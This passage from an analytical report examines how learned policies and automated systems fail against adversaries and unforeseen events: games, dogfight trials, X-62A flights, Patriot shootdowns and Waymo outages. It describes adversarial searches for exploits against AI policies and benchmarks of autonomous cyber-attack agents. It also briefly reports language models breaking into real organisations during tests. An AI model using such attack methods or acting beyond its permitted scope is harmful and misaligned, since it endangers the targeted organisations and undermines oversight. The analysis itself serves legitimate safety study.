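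More training did not help the victims recover. In the 50-situation game, a normally trained agent went from winning 0.05 a hand to losing 0.58 when moves were removed only during the test. After further training with moves missing, it lost 2.65 a hand. An agent that Kujur trained from scratch under the attacker's final choice of removals lost 2.71. The loss probably grew because the opponent was also learning and could take advantage of the missing moves.

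This may reflect a worse game rather than a failure to learn, since practice can't restore a move the player no longer has. The similar results for the two agents suggest that the reduced game was the main problem, rather than old habits. For armed forces, the more useful number may be the immediate loss of about 0.6, which is what a policy would lose if its options were cut in the middle of a crisis and it had no time to retrain.

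Random variety in training, which worked well for the coin, helped little here. Training with randomly missing moves reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 in one form and not at all in another. Kujur concludes that a defence should protect the few decisions where a missing move does the most harm.

No game in the study offered more than five moves, and Kujur makes no claim about continuous actions such as steering an aircraft. In the main tests, the attacker could see the victim's private cards and control which moves the software allowed. An attacker that saw only public information did less damage (−1.71 compared with −2.30), but still more than random removal (−0.98).

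### New addresses on an old network

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change. Its agents attacked a simulated company network with two local sections of five machines each. An agent started on an ordinary machine and had 100 steps to find a server, break into it and copy its data to a machine outside. The firewall was fixed, and nobody defended the network during the attack. The agents trained on five versions of the network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses, and then faced a sixth set of addresses, a change that a human attacker would hardly notice.

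| Agent | Successful attacks with the new addresses |
|---|---|
| Random choice among valid actions | 6% |
| DQN, two versions | 2–3% |
| Double DQN with a text encoder | 0% |
| Reptile, after practice on the new network | 3% |
| MAML, after practice on the new network | 40% |
| Language model with smaller trained models | 52% |
| Agent using concepts instead of addresses | 66% |
| Language model alone | 95% |

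The double DQN agent used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action. It won every time on the five training networks and never on the sixth. An encoder converted a text description of the network into numbers for the agent, but it produced very different numbers for situations that differed only in their addresses. The agent therefore treated a familiar network with new addresses as an unfamiliar one.

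Hiding the addresses did not always solve the problem. The plain DQN agents used 12 measurements that contained no addresses, such as how many services a machine was running. When trained and tested on the same network, they won 25% and 35% of the time. On the sixth network, they did worse than random choice.

The most successful of the agents that learned the task by trial and error replaced each address with a description, such as a machine with a certain port open. This worked because its designers already knew that the addresses would change and wrote rules to remove them. In a crisis, designers don't know in advance what will change. MAML and Reptile instead train an agent to adapt quickly, but agents trained with either method got 150 practice attacks on the new network before the test, which is more than most rivals would allow.

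gpt-oss-120b, a general language model with no training on this game, won 250 of 263 attacks, or 95%. It received the rules, examples of valid actions and a record of its last ten moves. In 12 of its 13 failures, it used up the invalid actions it was allowed. It had presumably learned from ordinary text that an address is just a label, which the double DQN agent did not learn from its five networks. Ondřej and colleagues note that calling a large model for every decision is expensive and makes the agent harder to understand. Their experiment covers only one kind of change in one scenario.

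### Unfamiliar puzzles

The best evidence on whether general models can cope with the unfamiliar comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what the moves do and how to win. When the test came out in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1%. After a rescoring, the best of those first results was 0.50%.

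The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder later reported 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, written after OpenAI dropped the planned release of its next model, still gives the September results as the record.

The 62.7% score came from the standard harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, a harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The standard one lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With another harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In July, OpenAI's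 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that these features had a similar effect on GPT-5.6. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is relevant to armed forces, which could choose their own harness.

Live Science reports that some researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy optimisation of its prompts rather than general intelligence. Even so, the best general models can now handle an unfamiliar environment. According to ARC Prize, Astra worked out the rules, wrote them down in a compact notation and planned moves from them. The agents that failed on the renumbered network did nothing like this.

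The result is more relevant to planning tools like COA-GPT than to Palmas's gun controller, which has no time to reason about each move.

### When an opponent chooses the unfamiliar part

ARC Prize says that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect and the goals are fixed. A rule that Astra works out on the fifth turn is therefore still true on the fiftieth. But a rival can watch a policy adapt and then change its own behaviour, like the second of Wiener's two devils.

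An adversary can also search for the unfamiliar situation that suits it best, as Kujur's attacker did. ARC-AGI-3 set the difficulty of its games by testing them on people, not by searching for puzzles that Astra would fail. Astra's high average is therefore weak evidence about its worst case.

Exploring is also riskier with an opponent. In a puzzle, a bad guess wastes little more than a few turns. In a crisis, if a policy sends an aircraft closer to see how the other side reacts, the other side may mistake this for the start of an attack. The rival can also teach the policy a false rule. It might turn its aircraft back at the same line every day for a month, until the model predicts that they will always turn back, and then fly past it. A fast learner could be easier to fool than a policy that never changes.

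The ability to learn new rules should help more when the rival isn't trying to deceive anyone. A new type of drone, or a government that holds its aircraft back to show restraint, is closer to an ARC puzzle because nobody designed the behaviour to mislead the model. But the model would still have to infer the rival's aims from a few ambiguous actions, and those aims might change. A test closer to this situation would let a second player change a puzzle's rules partway through, sometimes to trap the model and sometimes for unrelated reasons, and check whether the model could distinguish the two cases.

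## Trials against human opponents and in real aircraft

People can change their behaviour partway through a contest, to set a trap or just try something else. Several developers have invited the public to play against a finished policy, so thousands of people could try things its training had left out. Tests in real aircraft have given opponents much less freedom, but they add the physics and sensors that games lack.

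### Four days of public matches

OpenAI Five was a learned policy for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The network trained for ten months by self-play, playing 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI randomly varied the heroes and their equipment between games.

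In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single match does not prove that a policy can handle everything people might try. They therefore let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether creative or out-of-distribution play could beat it consistently. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies worked against an earlier program that played one-on-one Dota 2. Before the public matches, Irpan (2019) wrote on his blog that he fully expected somebody to find a gimmicky strategy that the new policy had trouble with.

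OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the main game had begun. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The bot's 42 defeats came against 29 teams. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first came after 459 games, more than six hours into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners of that game as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. GamesBeat adds that only 115 players beat the bot, most of whom held the game's highest rank.

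WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the policy's learning, so every team played the same version and teams repeated whatever had worked best. One team won ten games, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reports. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. How much the ten wins show depends on how many games that team lost. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said players had worked together to catalogue the policy's weaknesses but found no exploits as easy to carry out as those that work on hand-programmed bots.

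Irpan's prediction therefore came true for one team at most. However, the teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, while the adversary that found KataGo's ring weakness played about a million. The public matches are good evidence that strong players will seldom find a reliable exploit in a few days, but much weaker evidence about an opponent with the means to search for one.

OpenAI had also removed some sources of surprise in advance. The policy and its opponents could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and they could not use items that let one player control several units. When the publisher of Dota 2 changed the rules, OpenAI continued training on the new version before the policy played anyone. One change came eight days before the match with the world champions.

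OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but in a separate mode of the public event it played alongside people. OpenAI had assumed this would need special training and was surprised at how well it worked. People presumably do many things that a copy of the policy would not, so the policy could tolerate some unfamiliar behaviour, at least from teammates.

### StarCraft II

AlphaStar had faced professional StarCraft II players a few months earlier. On 24 January 2019, DeepMind showed recordings of AlphaStar beating two of them, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. AlphaStar used a different policy in every game, so neither player could study one policy over several games.

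MaNa then won a live game against a newer version, which had to move its view around the map as a person does and had trained for only a week. He repeatedly flew two units into AlphaStar's base and lifted them out when its army returned to defend. While the army went back and forth, MaNa built a stronger force. Such raids are a standard human tactic, but the policy failed to handle them. One game can't show whether the cause was the short training or a deeper weakness.

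DeepMind reported in *Nature* later that year that AlphaStar, after more league training, had reached the highest rank on the game's public ladder with all three factions, above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts so that opponents would not change their style against a machine. This makes the ranking a fair measure of strength, but opponents who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar had no reason to look for its particular weaknesses.

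### Hundreds of games against the same person

Opponents in a 2026 trial got far more practice. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for Generals.io, a browser game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, so a player can pretend to attack on one side while sending an army round the other. The policy trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current version.

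One frozen version then played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. Its results against people fell as their ratings rose:

| Human opponent's rating | Games | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 and above | 158 | 69.6% |

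Twenty-one people played the policy at least ten times in those two months, and each won fewer than half their games. Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, won 65 of 249. Another top player, shimatetsu, won 17 of 42, but only one of eight more games against the same version in September. A weakness that a strong player could find and exploit repeatedly would probably have shown up in results like these.

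The theory of self-play gives little reason to expect this from a policy that trains only against its latest version, because such training can cycle among strategies. Straka and colleagues installed a network whose weights were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. They suggest that this average keeps some ability to deal with opponents that the newest version no longer meets. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged network was stronger than the newest version at every point they tested, with an average advantage equivalent to winning about 59% of the games between them. This result is encouraging but not a proof, because the classical guarantee covers an average of strategies rather than an average of weights.

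Simple self-play doesn't always work this well. The developers of an earlier Generals.io policy found that training on wins and losses alone led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Straka's team used much more computing power and had an unusually accurate simulator. When the team replayed 10,000 recorded games in it, the board matched the real game's board after every turn. The game mechanics were therefore the same when the policy moved to the public ladder, and only the human opponents were new.

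The human opponents had no machine to help them search for weaknesses. Straka and colleagues tested the policy against human players and earlier bots, but did not train an adversary against it. We would also learn little about a strategy like the ring from a few hundred games by the best player in the world.

### A fighter pilot in a simulator

In 2019 and 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether learned policies could fly close-range air combat. Eight organisations entered agents that flew simulated F-16s. DeMay and colleagues built practice opponents for these agents at four skill levels. The simplest flew straight at a constant speed, like a cruise missile. The next changed height and speed slightly at set times. The third followed a script that matched the state of the fight to a prepared response, such as slowing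 down suddenly to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced learned by self-play without human input.

The winning agent was Falco, from a small company, Heron Systems. *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, describes how Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents that varied in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer credited this variety with making Falco robust.

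In August 2020, Falco fought an experienced Air Force F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, and won all five rounds in about ten minutes. It won mostly with very accurate shots from the front as soon as the two aircraft met. In the last round, Banger turned sharply up and down out of the plane of Falco's turns and took the fight down to the lowest altitude the rules allowed. He survived the first passes, which he had not managed before, but still lost.

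Flying low was a good idea. Heron's developer said that in earlier trials its agents had broken the altitude limit in almost half of the situations where they were defending. Heron then made fixing this its main aim for the final. A pilot who tried the same tactic seven months earlier might have won some rounds. Falco withstood a tactic that was new in that match, but its developers had already seen the weakness the tactic targeted and trained it away.

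The contest rules also limited what Banger could try. Falco received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, so Banger had no way to hide, jam a sensor or use a decoy. Each side scored damage by keeping the other inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long, with no gun to aim or fire. Banger also felt none of the forces a pilot endures in a real turn. Unlike Banger, Falco could not learn during the event, which put it at a disadvantage.

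Falco used tactics that Banger's training had not covered. Air Force pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet from each other and may not take shots from too far in front, but both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator. Banger said that he might be uncomfortable flying so close or taking a shot from the front, and that the agent would exploit this.

These results show that new behaviour does not always defeat a learned policy. OpenAI Five, the Generals.io policy and Falco usually beat human players, who had their own habits and ideas. But Falco fought Banger for only five rounds. Even if the rounds had been independent, winning all five would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on Falco's chance of losing a round. Also, none of the human opponents was confused about which game he was playing or trying to show that he wanted to stop. They all wanted to win, which kept much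 of their behaviour close to what the policies had met in training.

### From the simulator to the air

The first full-sized fighter flown by learned agents was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified for experiments. The Aviationist reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, in two programmes. In one, agents fought a simulated enemy at long range, and in the other they practised dogfighting against simulated aircraft flown by another AI agent.

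DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four teams tested agents with different starting positions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. A safety pilot on board could take over. The programme's manager said that the teams had no major problems but had met "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA does not say what they were. Such differences matter because small errors at each step can add up to a large loss over a long engagement, as the simulation lemma shows. But most dogfights are short, which limits this accumulation.

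The computer-generated opponents in these December flights could react to the X-62A, but they could not improvise as a person can, because they did only what their programs or training led them to do. They also could not produce unexpected readings on the X-62A's sensors, because the X-62A received their positions as data.

Flights against human pilots came later. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that dogfighting tests began in 2023 and put the aircraft against an F-16 flown by a human. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes an AI-controlled F-16 pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour with the Air Force secretary on board. Human pilots can react in ways that no one programmed, so these flights came closest to testing the AI against an opponent who could improvise.

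Flight tests usually need to limit the other pilot's freedom to do something new. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers try to examine one problem at a time and tightly control everything else. If the other pilot does something strange, the engineers may not be able to tell whether a bad result came from the agent, the sensors or the pilot. Safety also matters more than it does in a simulator, where Falco and Banger could ignore the 500-foot limit. A trial meant to surprise the agent would need a different design.

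### Missiles in randomised simulations

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on a project called HAVE REMY, which trained agents to dodge missiles. The project used domain randomisation, a method that changes the simulator's physics from one practice run to the next. For example, the aircraft might be a little heavier in one run and respond more slowly in another. If μ stands for all the settings that vary, training looks for a policy π with the highest value of

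average over μ of V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is how well the policy does in a simulator with those settings. A policy that does well across many slightly wrong simulators has a better chance of also doing well in the real aircraft. An engineer on the project told Aerospace America that the hope was for real conditions to fall within the combined range of all the simulated ones.

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations and moved the best to more realistic simulators. At least five reached the final stage, about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly until it dodged the missile, was hit, or broke a safety limit. Lockheed Martin reported over 100 test points, which are individual conditions or manoeuvres that a crew flies for measurement.

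The agents mostly behaved in the air as the crews expected. At times they used moves that a fighter pilot on the project did not recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The project team stressed that their aim was to see whether the agents' skills transferred to the aircraft, not to measure how often the agents escaped. In some scenarios no escape was possible.

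HAVE REMY is good evidence that training in many varied simulators (domain randomisation) can narrow the gap between simulation and flight. It provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to new behaviour by an adversary, because the missile was simulated and could not improvise. Domain randomisation covers only what the developers thought to vary. If they varied how tightly the missile could turn but always launched one missile at a time, the agent might cope well with a missile slightly more agile than any in its training, yet have no useful response to a second missile from another direction.

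The strange left turn would raise a separate problem in a crisis, because a learned agent's behaviour can also be new to the adversary. A rival's pilots might mistake an unfamiliar manoeuvre for the start of an attack.

### Intercepts with a real sensor

The Air Force took another step towards real conditions in April 2026 with a project called HAVE HEAT. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's own account, describes how an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A and intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a training jet. The company says it connected its agents to the aircraft and tested them on the ground within three months.

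DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Kohler, the test wing's chief spokesman, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that people locked onto the targets in the simulated dogfights of 2024, while the AI did so itself in the new tests. This removes one of the main artificial conditions of the AlphaDogfight Trials, because a real sensor gives incomplete and noisy information about the other aircraft.

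The T-38 had a human crew, but Kohler's account does not say whether the pilot could manoeuvre freely or had to fly an agreed path. In either case, even if the agent succeeded in all 27 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10%, and that bound would apply only to targets that behave like the T-38 did.

In the HAVE HEAT tests, an intercept meant flying the X-62A into a tactical position near its target. In a crisis, what the other aircraft does next may matter most. Under international rules, an intercepted aircraft rocks its wings to acknowledge the interception. Its crew might also change course in confusion, or slow down to show that they are not a threat. An agent whose task ends when it reaches the right position can complete that task without distinguishing between these responses, and the HAVE HEAT results do not cover them.

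### Faster feedback

The US government wants to turn experience into new software faster. In January 2026, it announced a military AI strategy with seven leading projects. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes one of them, Ender's Foundry, as a way to speed up AI-enabled simulation and its "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". That is, developers would use simulators to improve systems more quickly, and use what happens in operations to improve the simulators.

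HAVE REMY used a small version of this cycle. Lockheed Martin says its engineers matched the aircraft's behaviour in the simulator, tested changes and sent updated agents back to the X-62A within hours. A quick cycle should be especially useful for correcting errors in the simulated physics, because the same physical laws apply on the next flight. If the real aircraft rolls more slowly than the simulated one, a few flights may be enough to find and correct the difference.

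Feedback can also fix a weakness once someone has found it. Heron trained away its agents' habit of flying too low, and KataGo easily learned to beat each ring adversary. An armed force that met a new kind of decoy would benefit from a policy that could learn to recognise it within days.

The size of this benefit depends on how often the opponent changes tactics. Suppose the opponent introduces a new tactic every T days, and the developers need D days to record it, retrain the policy and install the update. If D is smaller than T, the policy is out of date for a fraction D/T of the time. With a new tactic every ten days, cutting the delay from five days to six hours reduces this fraction from 50% to 2.5%. In a long war where the same tactic appears many times, that could save many lives.

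In a crisis, the first encounter may decide whether a war begins, so a six-hour delay may be no better than a five-day one. There may also be too few encounters to learn from. OpenAI Five lost only 42 public games, which is very little experience compared with its ten months of self-play, and a crisis would produce far fewer examples. Developers would have to build many simulated variations of each encounter, as KataGo's developers did with ring positions, and their guesses about the rival would shape those variations.

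Records from operations also leave out much of what a policy needs to learn restraint. If a rival's aircraft approaches the border and turns back, radar can record the path, but not whether the pilot feared the defences, had orders to show restraint, or was lost. Developers must choose an explanation before they can simulate what the rival would have done if the policy had acted differently. If they choose the wrong one, faster feedback would only train the policy more quickly on a mistaken model of the rival.

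The quickest way to improve on this may be to test the policy against inventive human opponents before a crisis. Swarm Forge, another project in the strategy, pairs elite military units with technology companies to discover new ways of fighting with and against AI systems. The units could try to surprise a policy, and the results could go into the simulators. But people ordered to win will not behave like a rival that wants to back down, so the exercise would have to include that role.

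## Automated systems in service that met unforeseen events

In a trial, the organisers decide how far the other side may improvise. Nobody sets such limits for a system in service, so its record can include events that no one thought to test.

There is no well-known case of a learned military policy failing in a crisis between two states. This is weak evidence that such policies are safe, because many are still in trials and a government could keep a failure secret. The nearest cases all differ in some important way. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but its rules were written by people and a war had already started. Driverless cars use learned software in public, but no rival state is trying to outwit them. Language models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, but this happened because of mistakes in the test setup.

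*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines three cases in which armed forces shot down airliners, alongside the Patriot cases. In one, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran blamed human error, and no learned policy is known to have been involved. The Patriot cases are more useful here because investigators published more about how the software and the crews interacted.

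### Rules written for a different war

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, partly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote these rules, and Patriot learned none of them from practice.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer did almost everything else. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to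 confuse a missile with something harmless. Early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and crews were at first told not to use it.

Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control every step, so Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriots first reacted to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon account of the war. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire until their units changed to a manual mode. Most reports did not identify the January false alarms until after the war. Hawley writes that the Army nevertheless came home with too much trust in the automatic mode.

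### Two shootdowns in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

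As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile based on its flight profile and other signs, including its lack of reply to an identification signal. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them very broad. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

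The battery's equipment made the mistake harder to catch. It could send one type of identification signal, but not the type that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and had poor information about the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

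The crew had followed their rules of engagement. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to Hawley, commanders then put launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, apparently so that someone would take a second look before any launch. In April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but a launcher in automatic mode fires as soon as it is ready. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

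The standby order resembles the patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early. In both cases, people added a safeguard to an otherwise unchanged system, and the combination failed in a new way.

Official accounts of the second shootdown do not fully agree with Hawley's. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley maintains that there was a false track and that the launch crew probably did not know they had hit an aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified.

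The board also describes a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which then bombed a radar. In a crisis, a rival's pilot might respond to an automated mistake in the same way, so a Patriot crew could cause a battle without firing.

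### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack. But in thirty days of war, Patriot units encountered nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

A change in the ratio of aircraft to missiles can by itself make a good classifier unreliable. Suppose the software recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. (These numbers are invented, because Patriot's real ones are not public.) If it tracks equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, 99.9% of the objects it calls missiles are missiles. If it tracks 4,000 aircraft for each missile, it produces about four false alarms per missile, and only about 20% of the objects it calls missiles are missiles.

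A learned policy can have the same problem if attacks are much more common in its training than in use. Palmas's policy, for example, trained only on attacks. In a crisis short of war, there might be no attack, and then every alarm would be false.

The crews' training had a similar gap. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". An operator trained on the same assumptions as the software is less likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong. Hawley adds that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

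These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, or 18%. Two in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate far lower. All three figures describe the same events, and none would predict the number of mistakes in a crisis with different aircraft and rules.

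### Stopping a car with a traffic cone

Nobody was trying to deceive Patriot in either shootdown, but people have deliberately tried to stop driverless cars. These cars use both learned components and human-written rules, although companies do not publish exactly what each does.

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. *Armed With Traffic Cones, Protesters Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars*, an NPR report published by LAist, describes a car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. The group had stopped Waymo and Cruise cars this way dozens of times. Mission Local (2023) followed activists who stopped one car from each company within 45 minutes. Each car was stuck until company staff arrived, which could take as little as ten minutes.

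Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered NPR's questions about why a cone stopped their cars. The cone might have blocked a sensor, or a hand-written rule might have made the car stop when something touched it. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied open-source driving software, told NPR that ordinary objects could make such software behave dangerously, partly because its designers had made it too cautious. His findings do not cover Waymo or Cruise specifically, so the protests are not proof that a learned policy failed.

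The cone protests show how little an attacker may need. The protesters had no copy of the software and trained no opponent against it. One organiser said they had simply thought a cone on a car would make a funny image. The earlier attacks on Go programs took millions of queries, but here anyone could easily try an idea on a real car, and an idea that worked would work again the next night.

A military system would be harder to reach, although a rival could try simple tricks on a patrol drone at sea, such as surrounding it with fishing boats. The cars also failed by stopping, which their designers would presumably prefer to other failures. A weapon that holds fire whenever it meets something odd would avoid many terrible mistakes, but a rival who knew the rule could stop it at will. The same problem arises in the crisis game, where a side that always gives way encourages its rival to stand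 firm.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars began stopping at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand.

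The city's transport authority, SFCTA, records that the stopped Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., two hours after its press office said that the cars were still running and that it was monitoring the situation.

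Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes they ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But with so many signals out at once, the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and the people answering them fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

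So people's choices in designing the checks were part of the cause, even if the cars' learned software contributed by being unsure. The evidence doesn't settle how much each mattered. Before Waymo published this explanation, a spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* had also said that the power cut's effect on "local connectivity" delayed some confirmations. Too few helpers and a poor phone signal would both leave a car waiting, but they need different remedies.

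The two state regulators that license robotaxis said they were looking into the outage. In a submission to one of them, San Francisco said its records could not fully show how the cars had affected the emergency response, but it cited three events that affected the fire department and said dispatchers had waited a long time when they called for help. The figures of 7,000 crossings and 1,600 stoppages cannot be combined into a failure rate, because some cars may have stopped more than once at the same signal and others may have been stuck in traffic.

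### One flaw in every copy

A driver who hesitates at a dark traffic signal delays one car, but Waymo's cars all followed the same checks, so the power cut led many of them to request help at the same time.

Suppose each of N copies of a policy fails with probability p during a crisis. If the failures are independent, all N copies fail together with probability p^N. If every copy has the same flaw and meets the same trigger, that probability is p. Ten air-defence batteries, each with a 1% chance of failure, would all fail together about once in 10^20 crises if their failures were independent, but once in 100 with a shared flaw. The average number of failed batteries per crisis is 0.1 in both cases, so average performance alone does not show which case applies.

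Copies of the same software do not always fail together, because they receive different inputs. Some Waymo cars stalled on the same day that others crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. But when systems share software, their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. If Central Command was right that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, a commander might have treated their agreement as strong evidence. It would have been strong only if they had reached that view from separate information.

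Copies of a system can also overload the people who supervise them. If 800 cars each need help once every four hours, and ten people take a minute to answer each request, the helpers can answer 600 requests an hour and receive about 200, so the cars wait very little. If a power cut then makes every car need help after 15 minutes of driving, the helpers can't keep up. A waiting car can't ask again, so each car gets one answer about every 80 minutes and spends about 65 of them waiting. Keeping the waits short would take at least 50 helpers.

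These numbers are invented, but the same calculation would apply to a headquarters supervising many batteries if an unfamiliar event made all of them request a decision at the same time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. More staff might not be enough if the requests depend on each other. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car separately. Several batteries requesting a decision about the same aircraft would likewise need one consistent answer.

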